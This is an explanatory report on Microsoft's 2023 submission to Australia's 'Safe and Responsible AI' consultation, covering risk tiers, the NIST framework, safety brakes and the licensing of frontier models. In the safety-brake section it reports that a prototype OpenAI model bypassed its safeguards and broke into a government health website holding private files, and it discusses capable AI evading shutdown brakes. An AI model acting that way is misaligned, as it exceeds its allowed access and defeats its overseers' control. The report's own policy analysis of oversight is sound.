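# Microsoft's 2023 Submission to Australia's "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia" Consultation

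## The consultation and Microsoft's response

In mid-2023 Microsoft gave the Australian government its views on how to regulate artificial intelligence. Its written response ("the submission") addressed *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a discussion paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources ("the Department"). Governments and AI companies were arguing over three ideas in particular that year. The first was risk-based regulation, in which rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. The second was the safety framework, a published procedure that an organisation follows to find, measure and manage the risks of its AI. The third and most contentious was licensing, which would require a company to get government permission before it develops, deploys or hosts certain AI models.

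The submission is of interest mainly because Microsoft supplied some of the most advanced AI, while Australia had no company doing comparable work. Microsoft had built the supercomputer on which the American company OpenAI developed GPT-4, then one of the most capable AI models in the world, and it sold access to that model through its cloud service. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) refers to the most advanced AI as "not being developed in Australia". The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a study that uses Australia as its test case, found that this was still the case a year later and describes Australian institutions as closely tied to foreign software and cloud platforms. A government in that position can regulate the banks, hospitals and agencies that use AI in its country, but it has far less control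 over a laboratory in San Francisco and relies heavily on the companies concerned to explain what such a laboratory does.

### What the Department asked

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released the discussion paper on 1 June 2023, together with a scientific briefing on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council. In the accompanying government statement, *Safe and responsible AI*, he called the safe use of AI "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with". Australia already had AI ethics principles, and the latest budget had put $41 million towards responsible AI, through the National AI Centre and a programme for small and medium-sized businesses. The new paper was about what, if anything, to add to these measures.

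*Mind the Gap*, by the law firm Cornwalls, explains that the Department used "governance" to cover voluntary mechanisms as well as regulation, and "AI" to cover everything from simple algorithms that follow human-set rules to neural networks. The Department's paper also covered automated decision-making that involved no AI. It excluded national security, intellectual property, purely military uses and the effects of AI on jobs. The definitions mattered because a rule written for "AI" in this sense could apply to both a spreadsheet formula and GPT-4.

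The Department asked respondents 20 questions. Question 1 was about those definitions. Questions 2 to 5 covered gaps in existing law, non-regulatory measures, coordination across government, and foreign approaches that Australia might adapt. Questions 6 to 11 covered the public and private sectors, transparency, public trust, and whether to ban some high-risk applications outright. Question 12 was about the likely effect of bans on trade and the technology sector, and question 13 was about changes Australia might need to make to its system for checking conformity with standards.

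The last seven questions, 14 to 20, were about risk. Respondents could say whether they supported a risk-based approach, what its limits were, whether it suited some sectors or sizes of organisation better than others, and how to fit it into existing procedures such as privacy assessments. An attachment to the paper listed the elements of a possible scheme, and question 17 invited comment on them. The principle was that obligations should grow with risk, so that low-risk uses could go ahead freely. According to the Australian Government, the paper tied "high risk" to impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave as examples robots that use AI in surgery and self-driving cars that make decisions in real time.

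In Question 20, the Department asked whether a risk-based approach should be a tool that organisations adopt voluntarily or one that regulation mandates. It also asked whether the approach should apply to public bodies, private ones or both, and to developers (who build AI systems), deployers (who put them to use) or both. The Department had not ruled out either voluntary or binding rules. iTnews' *Federal govt opens submissions over safe use of AI* reported that the government wanted views on tools, frameworks and principles as well as on laws and mandatory standards.

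Only question 19 dealt directly with the kind of technology that Microsoft and OpenAI were selling. It asked how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose systems, such as large language models. Both of the paper's examples of high risk are uses of AI, which can be graded by what happens when they go wrong. A general-purpose model is hard to grade this way because it has no single use. The same system may draft a birthday message and summarise a patient's records. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, objected in its own response that the proposed approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks to public safety from the most capable models.

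None of the 20 questions mentioned licensing, so anyone who wanted to propose it had to do so in answer to a broader question, such as question 2 on possible regulatory action, question 5 on measures in other countries, or question 19. Some respondents did, and the government later listed licensing schemes for high-risk AI development among the ideas it had received.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first set a deadline of 26 July 2023, then extended it to 4 August. It received 510 submissions, about a fifth of them from individuals, and counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. The submissions were online by 22 September, as the Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for Australian authors and publishers, announced in *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023). The public archive omits some submissions because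 respondents asked for privacy. The Department's *Published responses* gives the number of public submissions as 448 in its introduction and 447 in the counter above the list.

### Microsoft's position in mid-2023

Microsoft had set out its own programme, which depends on a few terms, a week before the Australian paper appeared. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad body of data, such as billions of pages of public text, that can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many applications. Developers had previously trained a separate, smaller model for each task, such as translation, using examples that people had labelled. GPT-4 is a foundation model, and in 2023 it powered OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and a growing number of other companies' products. A frontier model, which Microsoft called a "highly capable" model, is a foundation model at or near the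 limit of current capability. Under a licensing regime, a company needs a regulator's approval before it can begin, whereas most regulation, such as ordinary safety law, lets it go ahead and holds it accountable afterwards for any breach.

The programme was a white paper of 25 May 2023 ("the Blueprint"), introduced by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president. In *Governing AI*, Smith (2023) made five proposals: build on government-led safety frameworks; require "safety brakes" (a built-in means of shutting a system down) for AI that controls critical infrastructure; create a legal framework that follows the structure of the technology; promote transparency and give academics and nonprofits access to AI; and form public-private partnerships to deal with the social problems AI brings. The third proposal divides AI into three layers, each with its own legal duties. From top to bottom,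 they are applications, the products people use, such as GitHub's coding assistant Copilot; models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4; and infrastructure, the data centres where models are trained and run, such as those of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft thought existing law would often be enough for applications, but it wanted a new regulator to apply new rules, including licences, to highly capable models and the data centres behind them.

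Microsoft had business at every layer, since it owned GitHub, ran Azure and was OpenAI's closest commercial partner. The Blueprint therefore proposed how to divide legal duties among Microsoft, its partner and their customers. Where each duty fell had commercial consequences for Microsoft, but that is no reason to dismiss the proposal, since few others knew as well how the layers fitted together.

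The Blueprint was also written largely for US policymakers. Its first point builds on the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it suggests an executive order to spread that framework through federal purchasing. Microsoft adjusted how it presented the programme abroad. Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), published on 29 June, repeats the call for safety brakes but ties it to the debate in Europe, where developers of high-risk systems were about to become legally responsible for safety measures.

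Microsoft took two further steps in July, while the Australian consultation was open. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including Microsoft. In its own commitments document, Microsoft (2023) promised, among other things, that people independent of its product teams would test high-risk systems for weaknesses. On 26 July, the day the Department had originally planned to close submissions, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on the safety of frontier models.

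### What is known of the submission

The Department's archive should include Microsoft's submission, but the list of respondents there shows no entries, and no copy has been found elsewhere. The submission's exact date, signatory and length, and the full set of questions it answers, are therefore unknown.

Contemporary accounts confirm that Microsoft made a submission. The consultancy elevenM, which had also made one, discussed proposals from Microsoft and Google in the podcast episode *#76 AI regulation in Australia* (28 August 2023). The Department had not yet published the responses, but several were circulating, and the episode's notes list an Australian Financial Review report on Microsoft's. Microsoft had therefore made its views known by late August, presumably before the 4 August deadline.

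Microsoft asked for a more specific definition of foundation models, according to a paraphrase by HSF Kramer (2023), a law firm then called Herbert Smith Freehills, which surveyed a sample of the published submissions, including its own. The request answers question 1. Respondents disagreed even about the definitions. Researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society warned that any definition would soon be out of date. The design software company Canva wanted Australia to follow global definitions and to separate generative AI from other kinds, while Amazon Web Services preferred a definition based on the technology's distinctive features.

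The firm named Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI as supporters of risk-based regulation. It also reported that OpenAI recommended registration and licensing requirements for future generations of foundation models. It did not mention Microsoft on either subject. The omission is weak evidence of Microsoft's views, because the article is a short survey of a few respondents.

The Blueprint is good evidence of what Microsoft believed, or at least advocated, in mid-2023, but it cannot establish what the company told the Department. The law firm's paraphrase establishes that only for the definition of foundation models. Microsoft probably did not contradict the Blueprint in Australia, because it had endorsed OpenAI's call for licensing in May, OpenAI then made a similar case to the Department, and a company seldom reverses a published policy within ten weeks. But the submission could have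 agreed with the Blueprint and still left out half of it, and Microsoft had reason to be selective. The Department had not asked about licences, Australia had no frontier developer to license, and Microsoft had fitted its case to local law in the European version.

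## Risk-based regulation and who carries the duties

Microsoft's one confirmed request to the Department was for a more specific definition of foundation models. The discussion paper came with a "possible draft" of risk-based regulation, and the paper's definitions would help determine which companies had duties under it.

### The draft tiers

The draft sorted uses of AI into three tiers by how serious their effects could be and how long they would last. The table follows the summary in Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, a law firm's briefing from the consultation period.

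| Tier | Possible effects | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Chess programs; spam filters; chatbots that direct customers to services | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, training for users |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | A first assessment of a business borrower's creditworthiness; generative AI that assesses teachers and students | Detailed self-assessment specific to the use, plain-language notices, further risk management |
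| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots; real-time decisions in self-driving cars | Impact assessment that outside experts review, published explanations, further risk management |

In *Calculated risk*, the lawyer North (2023) describes each duty in the draft. Organisations would tell people when AI might materially affect them, explain its decisions to users, experts and regulators, and perhaps name an employee responsible for oversight. Monitoring would range from internal checks to external audits. A person would have to sign off on some high-risk decisions, though the Department conceded that this could be too burdensome where a system makes very many decisions. The draft followed the European Union's model but had no top tier of banned uses.

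*An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023) says that each organisation would consider the risk level of its own application and work out its duties from that. The criteria also left out likelihood, at least as the law firms summarised them. HSF Kramer reported that Google and the Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, told the Department that rules should depend on a harm's likelihood as well as its severity.

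### What Microsoft's definition would change

According to HSF Kramer, Microsoft made the request because it wanted the definition to recognise that foundation models are a narrow class of AI models and that companies do not deploy them directly to users. Both points affect who would have duties.

The first limits how many models count as foundation models. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) proposed a much wider definition in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues, 2023). It covered any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A modest language model that a university releases for free could meet that definition as easily as GPT-4. If Australia wrote special rules for foundation models, which the consultation's question 19 left open,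 a narrower definition would exempt most developers from them.

The second point matters more for a tiered scheme. Because the tiers graded uses, a tier would apply to the application rather than the model behind it, and the duties would fall on whoever ran the application. Microsoft would have those duties for Bing Chat, while another company would have them for a product it built on a model rented from Microsoft.

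The definition describes the technology fairly, and it also suits a business that rents out models. Whether it would leave developers with few duties depends on the rest of the law. In the Blueprint, Microsoft paired this division of labour with separate legal duties for the most capable models. Without those duties, the definition would mostly shift responsibility towards customers.

The Blueprint relies mainly on existing law to govern AI applications. Smith argued that using AI does not excuse a company that breaks the law. Regulators would need new expertise to enforce existing rules. A medicines regulator, for example, would need people who can judge how a company used AI in a clinical trial. Microsoft also accepted some role for risk categories. It supported a public national registry of high-risk AI systems, with an overview of each system and the measures taken to make it safe.

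### A bank that rents a model

Suppose an Australian bank builds a tool that gives each business loan application a preliminary score. The bank pays to use GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. OpenAI trained the model and Microsoft hosts it, while the bank writes the instructions, supplies the applicants' data and sets the passing score.

The tool is medium risk under the draft tiers because it closely matches one of the Department's examples. The bank would have to complete a detailed self-assessment, tell applicants in plain language that it uses AI, and manage the remaining risks. OpenAI's and Microsoft's duties are unclear because the Department was still asking whether developers, deployers or both should carry them.

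Under the three layers, the bank is responsible for the lending decision under existing lending laws. The Blueprint gives a very similar example, in which a bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it approves mortgages, even if it uses AI. OpenAI would need a licence if GPT-4 counted as highly capable, and Microsoft would need one for the data centre, but those licences concern safety and security and have little to do with loans. Microsoft also promised to help customers deploy AI lawfully, though this promise is not a legal duty.

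If the tool marks down businesses owned by women, both schemes would put responsibility on the bank first. The tiers would have required the bank to check for such bias before launch, whereas a discrimination claim usually comes after someone has been refused a loan. Smith argued that a company can often test for effects like this only at the application level. His argument is a good one when it comes to finding the bias, because OpenAI never sees the bank's applicants.

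The argument for making the last company in the chain responsible is weaker when it comes to fixing a problem. Weatherall and colleagues argued that responsibility cannot rest only with that company, because the developer of a foundation model may be the only one able to fix some problems, including bias. A bank that uses GPT-4 can rewrite its instructions or change supplier, but it cannot retrain the model. The Blueprint has a law for the bank's conduct and a licence for the model's dangers, but neither covers an ordinary defect in a rented model. A contract could cover such a defect if the bank has enough bargaining power to get the terms it needs.

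### Whether tiers fit the risks

A single risk level may also be a poor way to regulate the loan tool. The Gradient Institute's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023) objected that risk has more than one dimension. A system can be very likely to discriminate but very unlikely to spread misinformation. If the law attaches a fixed list of controls to each tier, some will do nothing about the risk that matters and others will cost money for no benefit. A business already under sector rules may also face conflicting rules for AI, and a developer may redesign a product so that it no longer counts as AI.

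Gradient proposed instead to use existing sector and general law for applications, update it where AI creates new risks, and set up an expert body to help regulators. It wanted separate rules for frontier models. This is close to the Blueprint's structure, and Gradient is a nonprofit institute with no model to sell. Gradient went further than Microsoft in suggesting that consumer law could impose basic quality standards on software, including for data and reliability. National Australia Bank, which could be in the position of the bank in the example, also preferred existing law. According to HSF Kramer, it supported new AI rules only where they would close a gap.

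Defenders of tiers can reply that a tier need only determine how thoroughly a company must assess its system's risks. A medium rating would require the bank to assess its own loan tool, and the bank should discover the discrimination and choose a remedy during that assessment. The EU's AI Act, then still in draft, worked partly in this way. Weatherall and colleagues explain that legislators assigned kinds of use to risk categories, and companies with high-risk systems then had to identify their particular risks and choose measures against them. This approach answers most of Gradient's complaint about mismatched controls, but it does not help with frontier models, which may be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for them.

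Relying on existing law works only where that law covers the harm. Weatherall and colleagues argued that in Australia, unlike in similar countries, some harms from AI have no legal remedy. Weatherall and another ADM+S contributor also contributed to Gradient's submission, so the two documents are not fully independent, but they emphasise different points. ADM+S supported risk-based regulation, mainly because it can prevent harm at the design stage, but on the condition that companies face consequences when they ignore a risk. That requires both laws against the harm and regulators able to enforce them.

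ADM+S was also concerned about the wording of the tiers. The Department's criteria treat a "reversible" effect as a sign of low risk, but a brief harm can still be severe. A government can restore welfare payments it cut by mistake, but by then the person may have missed the rent and become homeless. ADM+S also cited Robodebt, the Australian government scheme that wrongly raised debts against welfare recipients. Robodebt used simple, decades-old automation, so a risk scheme limited to AI would have missed it.

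### Who classifies, and who writes the rules

Weatherall and colleagues called the question of who rates a system's risk a core one, since the company that knows the system best may also save the most by understating that risk. The EU instead lists high-risk uses in law, but its list also covers harmless systems. For example, a tool that helps process exam results is not necessarily high risk, although one that awards the grades would be.

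As compromises, ADM+S suggested that the law could treat certain uses as higher risk by default but let a company justify a lower rating in a written assessment, kept for a possible audit. The law could also require a named person to endorse each classification and the reasons for it. These are good answers to the incentive problem because they leave the first judgement with the company that has the information and make a false judgement easier to punish. Microsoft's proposed registry would help a little by letting outsiders see which systems a company had declared, but it would not reveal a system the company had wrongly rated as low risk.

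*Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023), by the campaign group Reset.Tech Australia, supports a risk-based approach provided regulators or legislators write the criteria. It rejects voluntary schemes and co-regulation, in which industry drafts a code and the law gives it force. Its evidence comes from Australia's recent experience with online platforms. Only eight, including Microsoft, had signed the voluntary code on misinformation, while services known for spreading false claims, such as Telegram, had not. The eSafety Commissioner sent back industry's draft online safety codes as too weak, then later accepted six and rejected two for good. In a poll of 1,502 adults, 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes.

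By contrast, Belinda Dennett, director of corporate affairs at Microsoft's Australian office, told a parliamentary inquiry into competition that Microsoft favoured starting with principles and then moving to self-regulation or co-regulation, to find out where government-led rules should fall. She thought the biggest risk was that the government would try to devise a solution on its own. Brookes reports this in *Microsoft’s warning against sovereign data and tech capability*. The hearing may have come before or after the submission. Brookes wrote that the government was "understood to be exploring" rules specific to AI, which suggests some time around the consultation.

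The usual case for Dennett's sequence is speed. Mellis and Thomas note that industry can often write a code faster than parliament can pass a law, and can update it more easily when the technology changes. Reset.Tech's examples are strong evidence against purely voluntary codes, since the worst platforms did not join. They are weaker evidence against co-regulation, because the eSafety Commissioner could refuse a weak code and did. The process was slow, though, and Reset.Tech argued that smaller companies end up relying on the large platforms to lead the drafting. In AI, the large companies would include Microsoft.

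Dennett's position also sounds milder than the Blueprint, which called for a new regulator and licences. The two are compatible if she was speaking about AI in general and the Blueprint's stricter rules applied only to a few models. But a member of parliament who heard only Dennett would not have learned that Microsoft wanted some companies to need a licence.

### From mandatory guardrails back to existing law

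The Australian Government at first moved towards binding rules. In its January 2024 interim response, it accepted that existing frameworks did not fully address the risks of AI (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australian Government’s interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*). It said it was considering mandatory guardrails and, in the meantime, would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and labels for AI-generated material, and appoint an expert advisory body.

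The Australian Government proposed the guardrails, ten duties for high-risk AI, in September 2024. Its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, reused the title of the 2023 discussion paper and called the current regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. According to Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia*, the first five duties were to publish an accountability process; manage risks; protect systems and check the quality and origin of data; test models and monitor them after release; and make human control possible.

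These duties would apply to organisations that develop high-risk AI as well as those that deploy it, a question the Department had left open in 2023. In the loan example, both the developer and the bank would have to show that they had met their duties, provided that lending counted as high risk and the law applied to a foreign developer. The government had still not decided how to treat general-purpose models. It asked whether all of them should meet the guardrails, whether only some guardrails should apply, or whether such models needed extra ones.

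It also offered three legal routes: amend existing laws, pass a framework law that would work through them, or pass a dedicated AI Act. The Tech Council of Australia (TCA), an industry body, welcomed the proposals, including the risk-based approach and the range of legal options.

The government did not turn the guardrails into law. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law, which remained the foundation of its approach in 2026. The bank in the example is therefore responsible for its loan decisions, much as the Blueprint said it should be at the applications layer. This is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, because Gradient and National Australia Bank had also argued for existing law. Gradient and ADM+S had also wanted the government to repair that law, and dropping the guardrails did not add remedies for harms where existing law offers none.

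On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a national address on AI at the University of Sydney, and Microsoft responded with a statement of support. Jane Livesey, president of Microsoft Australia and New Zealand, endorsed a single national framework with central coordination of AI policy. She argued that this would give businesses more certainty and make the public confident that standards were consistent. Microsoft had a large stake in the policy, having committed A$25 billion in April to new digital infrastructure in Australia by the end of 2029. Livesey's *A blueprint for Australia’s success in the AI era* did not specify what duties the framework should contain or how to divide them between developers and their customers. Dennett had earlier made a similar complaint about coordination, telling the parliamentary inquiry that Australian technology rules overlapped without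 coordination and that technology companies came under several ministers.

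## Safety frameworks and brakes for critical infrastructure

A bank that is legally responsible for its loan decisions still needs a way to find faults in its scoring tool, and a safety framework provides one. In the Blueprint, Microsoft favoured the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Microsoft also wanted the law to require safety brakes for AI that controls power grids or water systems.

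### The NIST framework

NIST released its framework in January 2023, after a year and a half of work. Congress had called for it in a 2020 law, and government agencies, civil society groups and technology companies, including Microsoft, helped to develop it. Organisations choose whether to use it. It has four functions, which the bank could apply to its loan tool as follows:

- Govern: the bank decides who is responsible for the tool, what rules they follow and who can withdraw it.
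- Map: staff work out whom the tool affects and what could go wrong, such as lower scores for businesses owned by women.
- Measure: they test for that problem, for example by comparing the scores of similar businesses with male and female owners.
- Manage: the bank decides which problems to deal with first, then fixes, restricts or withdraws the tool and keeps watching it.

The framework does not set a pass mark, so the bank decides how large a gap in scores to tolerate, within the limits of discrimination law. This lets almost any organisation use the framework, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an organisation has followed it properly.

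### Spreading it through purchasing

Microsoft promised the White House that it would implement the framework across its AI services over the summer of 2023. Smith wrote that the company's internal rules were already closely aligned with it, so the promise probably changed little.

Microsoft also promised independent tests of high-risk systems, known as red teaming. The practice comes from cybersecurity, and Microsoft had extended it to privacy and fairness. The testers would test systems before release, as in the financial services industry. They would be under less pressure than the product team to meet a launch date, but they could still be Microsoft employees. In its July commitments, Microsoft (2023) added that it would share summaries of the tests with "key stakeholders as appropriate", which left the company to decide who saw them.

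Smith proposed an executive order on federal purchasing to get other companies to use the NIST framework. It would cover "critical decision systems", meaning AI that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Federal agencies could buy these systems only from suppliers that had declared ("self-attested") that they met a minimum standard for using the framework. A new NIST office could set that standard. The government already used similar declarations for its suppliers' cybersecurity. Smith also suggested standard contract terms, training for purchasing officials and a requirement that agencies follow the framework when they develop AI themselves.

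A government could adopt this plan quickly because it can change what it buys without waiting for a new law. But a careless supplier could sign the declaration without meeting the minimum standard, since Smith's plan had an office to set the standard but no inspections to check compliance. Without checks, the declaration could easily become a box-ticking exercise. Tom Daemen, who led Microsoft's legal and government affairs teams in Australia and New Zealand, told the Australian Financial Review during the consultation that businesses were wrongly treating AI like "a procurement tick box".

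The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House are hard to check from outside. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the available evidence. Google received a passing score for reporting its models' capabilities because it had published test results for its Gemini models. IBM failed on sharing information with government because the researchers found no evidence of a sustained way of doing so for its Granite models, though it may have shared information privately. A purchasing rule would work better if suppliers had to submit their test results with the declaration.

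There is no record of whether Microsoft recommended any of this to Australia, or whether the submission named NIST, international standards or Australia's own AI Ethics Principles. The Australian principles date from 2019, are voluntary, and are more general than the NIST framework. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) reproduces the accountability principle, under which identifiable people should be responsible for each phase of a system's life and human oversight should be possible. An organisation could use NIST's four functions to pursue that aim.

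Microsoft adapted the proposal for Japan later in 2023. In that edition, Smith presented the NIST framework as a template and added ISO/IEC 42001, a forthcoming international standard for how organisations manage AI. He suggested that governments write either NIST's framework or other international standards into their purchasing rules. The Japanese edition does not show whether Microsoft made the same suggestion to Australia.

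### How a safety brake would work

Smith argues that people will accept a dangerous machine if they can trust it to stop. His example is Elisha Otis's demonstration at the New York World's Fair in 1854. Otis cut the cable holding up his lift in front of a crowd, and a brake caught the lift at once. An AI system with a safety brake would be able to detect its own unintended behaviour and disengage or shut down when it occurred.

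As a starting point for discussion, Smith suggested requiring brakes for AI systems that affect large networks, take in or direct something physical, run with at least some autonomy, and could cause large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

Suppose a city's water utility uses AI to control its pumps, valves and chlorine dosing. The AI reads sensors throughout the network and changes the settings every few minutes while an operator watches from a control room. This system meets all four tests: it controls a network that serves the whole city, moves physical equipment, acts without waiting for approval, and could make thousands of people ill by getting a dose wrong.

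The same utility has an AI assistant that answers customers' billing questions. It also acts with some autonomy, but a wrong answer cannot contaminate the water, and Smith gave customer service as an example of a low-risk use. The tests depend on what each system controls, even if both run on the same foundation model. If the utility later let the assistant close valves when customers reported a burst pipe, the assistant might need a brake too.

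Smith's proposal would create four duties for the water system:

- The government defines the class of systems that need brakes, and this one falls within it.
- The developer builds in the brake. If the chlorine dose leaves a safe range, for example, the AI could lose control of the pumps to a simple controller with fixed settings. Just switching everything off could leave the city without water.
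- The utility tests the brake in its own plant and monitors the system, in regular contact with its data centre provider and regulators.
- The AI runs only in a licensed data centre, whose operator has a separate way to intervene if the first brake fails. The utility could qualify for a licence and run its own.

The Blueprint is inconsistent about who must build the brake. The foreword gives this duty to the operators of these systems, while the detailed proposal gives it to the developers. The detailed version is more practical, because a utility that buys its AI from another company may be unable to change how the system works, but the developer has access to the design.

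No known account of the submission mentions safety brakes, so Microsoft may or may not have proposed them to Australia.

### Whether a capable system could get around the brake

Smith anticipated the main objection, that an AI more capable than people might predict what its operators would do and work around the brake. He replied that the AI of 2023 could not do this. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude model for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and concluded that neither was capable enough. Smith accepted that later models might be, and called for the whole industry to commit to testing for such abilities.

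Smith's reply no longer holds because nobody can now take for granted that the most advanced models cannot escape human control. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training, broke into an Australian government website for health statistics and reached a section that held private files. The model got around limits on its access, which is different from disabling a shutdown mechanism, and the AI in a water plant may be far simpler.

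Brakes can still be useful if they do not depend on the AI's cooperation. A chlorine pump that physically cannot exceed a safe rate will limit the dose whatever the software does. The separate control in the data centre also works without the AI's cooperation, but a person has to know something is wrong before using it. OpenAI did not alert the Australian government to the June breach until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

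### What Australia adopted

Australia took up the idea of a safety framework in September 2024, when it released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The National AI Centre developed the standard, and the first version was mainly for organisations that use AI from other developers. According to the Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, it had ten guardrails and drew on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. The government therefore adopted part of what Microsoft recommended in the Blueprint, though NIST's framework was well known and Australia had many other reasons to use it.

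Nine of the voluntary standard's ten guardrails matched the mandatory ones that the government proposed on the same day. The tenth mandatory guardrail would have made organisations assess and certify their compliance, whereas the voluntary one recommended consulting the people their AI affects. Organisations were also supposed to keep records that would let outsiders assess them, but the standard did not require anyone to carry out an assessment. This was weaker than Smith's purchasing rule, which would at least have required suppliers to sign a declaration to win a contract. The standard also called for meaningful human oversight, which a water utility might achieve with an attentive operator and no automatic brake.

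In 2025, the government followed the standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) also lists as voluntary. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* explains that the government set up an AI Safety Institute under the National AI Plan to test emerging AI and advise existing regulators.

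The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, a binding law, already covered critical infrastructure in sectors including utilities, banking and cloud services. Its duties include managing risks and reporting cyber incidents. The AI in the water example would probably come under the utility's general duty to manage risk, rather than a specific duty to install and test a brake.

In a letter to an independent review of the Act, Microsoft (2025) advised against detailed rules for AI because it thought they could soon become obsolete or even do harm. It suggested a general requirement for "resilience-by-design", meaning that organisations should build systems that can withstand and recover from a wide range of threats. A brake could be one way to meet that requirement, but the letter did not mention brakes, although the review was an obvious opportunity to propose them for Australian infrastructure.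 Microsoft may not have abandoned the idea, since the review was mostly about cybersecurity.

Microsoft also asked for a way to exempt some companies from the government's last-resort powers to intervene in their systems. To qualify, a company would need mature security, a record of cooperation and good plans for handling incidents. Microsoft argued that outside intervention in a complex cloud could cause outages and create new weaknesses. The technical concern is reasonable, since a cloud company knows its own systems best. But if the AI for the water supply ran in an exempt company's cloud, the government would have to rely on that company to use the second brake.

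The government turned towards binding rules for AI companies in 2026. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced standards in July that were largely about data centres' use of energy and water. By October the government was also consulting on the safety of frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). On 10 November, after the OpenAI breach became public, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six standards for AI companies.

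*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that companies would have to publish and maintain safety frameworks, allow independent assessment of their models and tell the government about cybersecurity incidents. The regulator could impose heavy penalties. These standards would provide the outside checks that self-attestation lacks, but they still need legislation, which the government expects to introduce in early 2027. None of the six standards specifically requires a safety brake.

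Microsoft published a framework of this kind, the Frontier Governance Framework, in February 2025. It commits the company to testing its most capable models for advanced autonomy and for the ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

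## Licensing frontier models and the data centres that run them

Under Microsoft's 2025 promise to pause work on a dangerous model, Microsoft itself decides whether to pause. In the Blueprint, it had wanted a government agency to make that kind of decision by licensing highly capable models and the data centres that run them.

Smith said the American developers of the time had high safety standards, but he did not think the public should have to rely on their self-restraint. Other developers might be less careful or want to use AI as a weapon. Even careful developers had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only after releasing it to a controlled group of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the US Congress for a licensing regime a week earlier, and Smith endorsed the request.

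### Which models would need a licence

Smith wanted to license only a small number of models, so the law would need a threshold. The simplest measure is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so they can tell in advance whether they need a licence. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold would start to miss dangerous models.

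The alternative to a compute threshold is to list the abilities that matter for safety and security, and to license any model that has them. Smith thought this would last longer but be harder to write. He proposed starting with compute and moving to abilities "in short order", with Microsoft and other developers helping governments set the threshold. He gave no compute figure or list of abilities.

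A threshold based on abilities is also awkward when a developer needs a licence before training, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The regulator would have to predict the model's abilities, probably from the compute the developer planned to use, so compute would have been hard to drop altogether as a measure.

### What a developer would have to do

The licence would impose duties throughout a model's life:

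- Before training, the developer notifies the regulator of any large training run.
- During development, it looks for dangerous abilities and unexpected breakthroughs, and the model has to pass several checkpoints.
- Before release, its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively.
- At release, the limits on the model depend on the assessed risk and on how well users, regulators and others can manage what remains.
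- After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model to check that the safeguards work and that people remain in control of it.

Developers would also have to tell the regulator promptly about anything that affected safety. Fortune (2023) quoted Smith's view that a "new government agency" would best implement the new rules. He did not propose the results a model would need to pass, which are the hardest part to settle and would determine how strict the scheme was.

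### Data centres and "KY3C"

Smith wanted data centres to be licensed as well because they are easier to control than models. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can easily copy them to another country. The equipment that produces them is much harder to hide. The supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips when it opened in 2020.

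To get a licence, a data centre operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. It would then have to protect the models it hosted and exchange information about threats with their developers and the regulator. It might also have to report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run, which would help the regulator catch developers who had not applied for a licence. For AI that controls critical infrastructure, the operator would provide the second safety brake.

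Smith adapted part of this from banking. "Know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are, assess the risk they pose and watch for suspicious transactions. His version, "KY3C", has three parts:

- Know your cloud: the developer of a highly capable model runs it only in licensed data centres, which may be its own.
- Know your customer: for sensitive uses, the data-centre operator knows who has access to the model.
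- Know your content: people can tell when AI has made or altered material such as a video or an audio recording.

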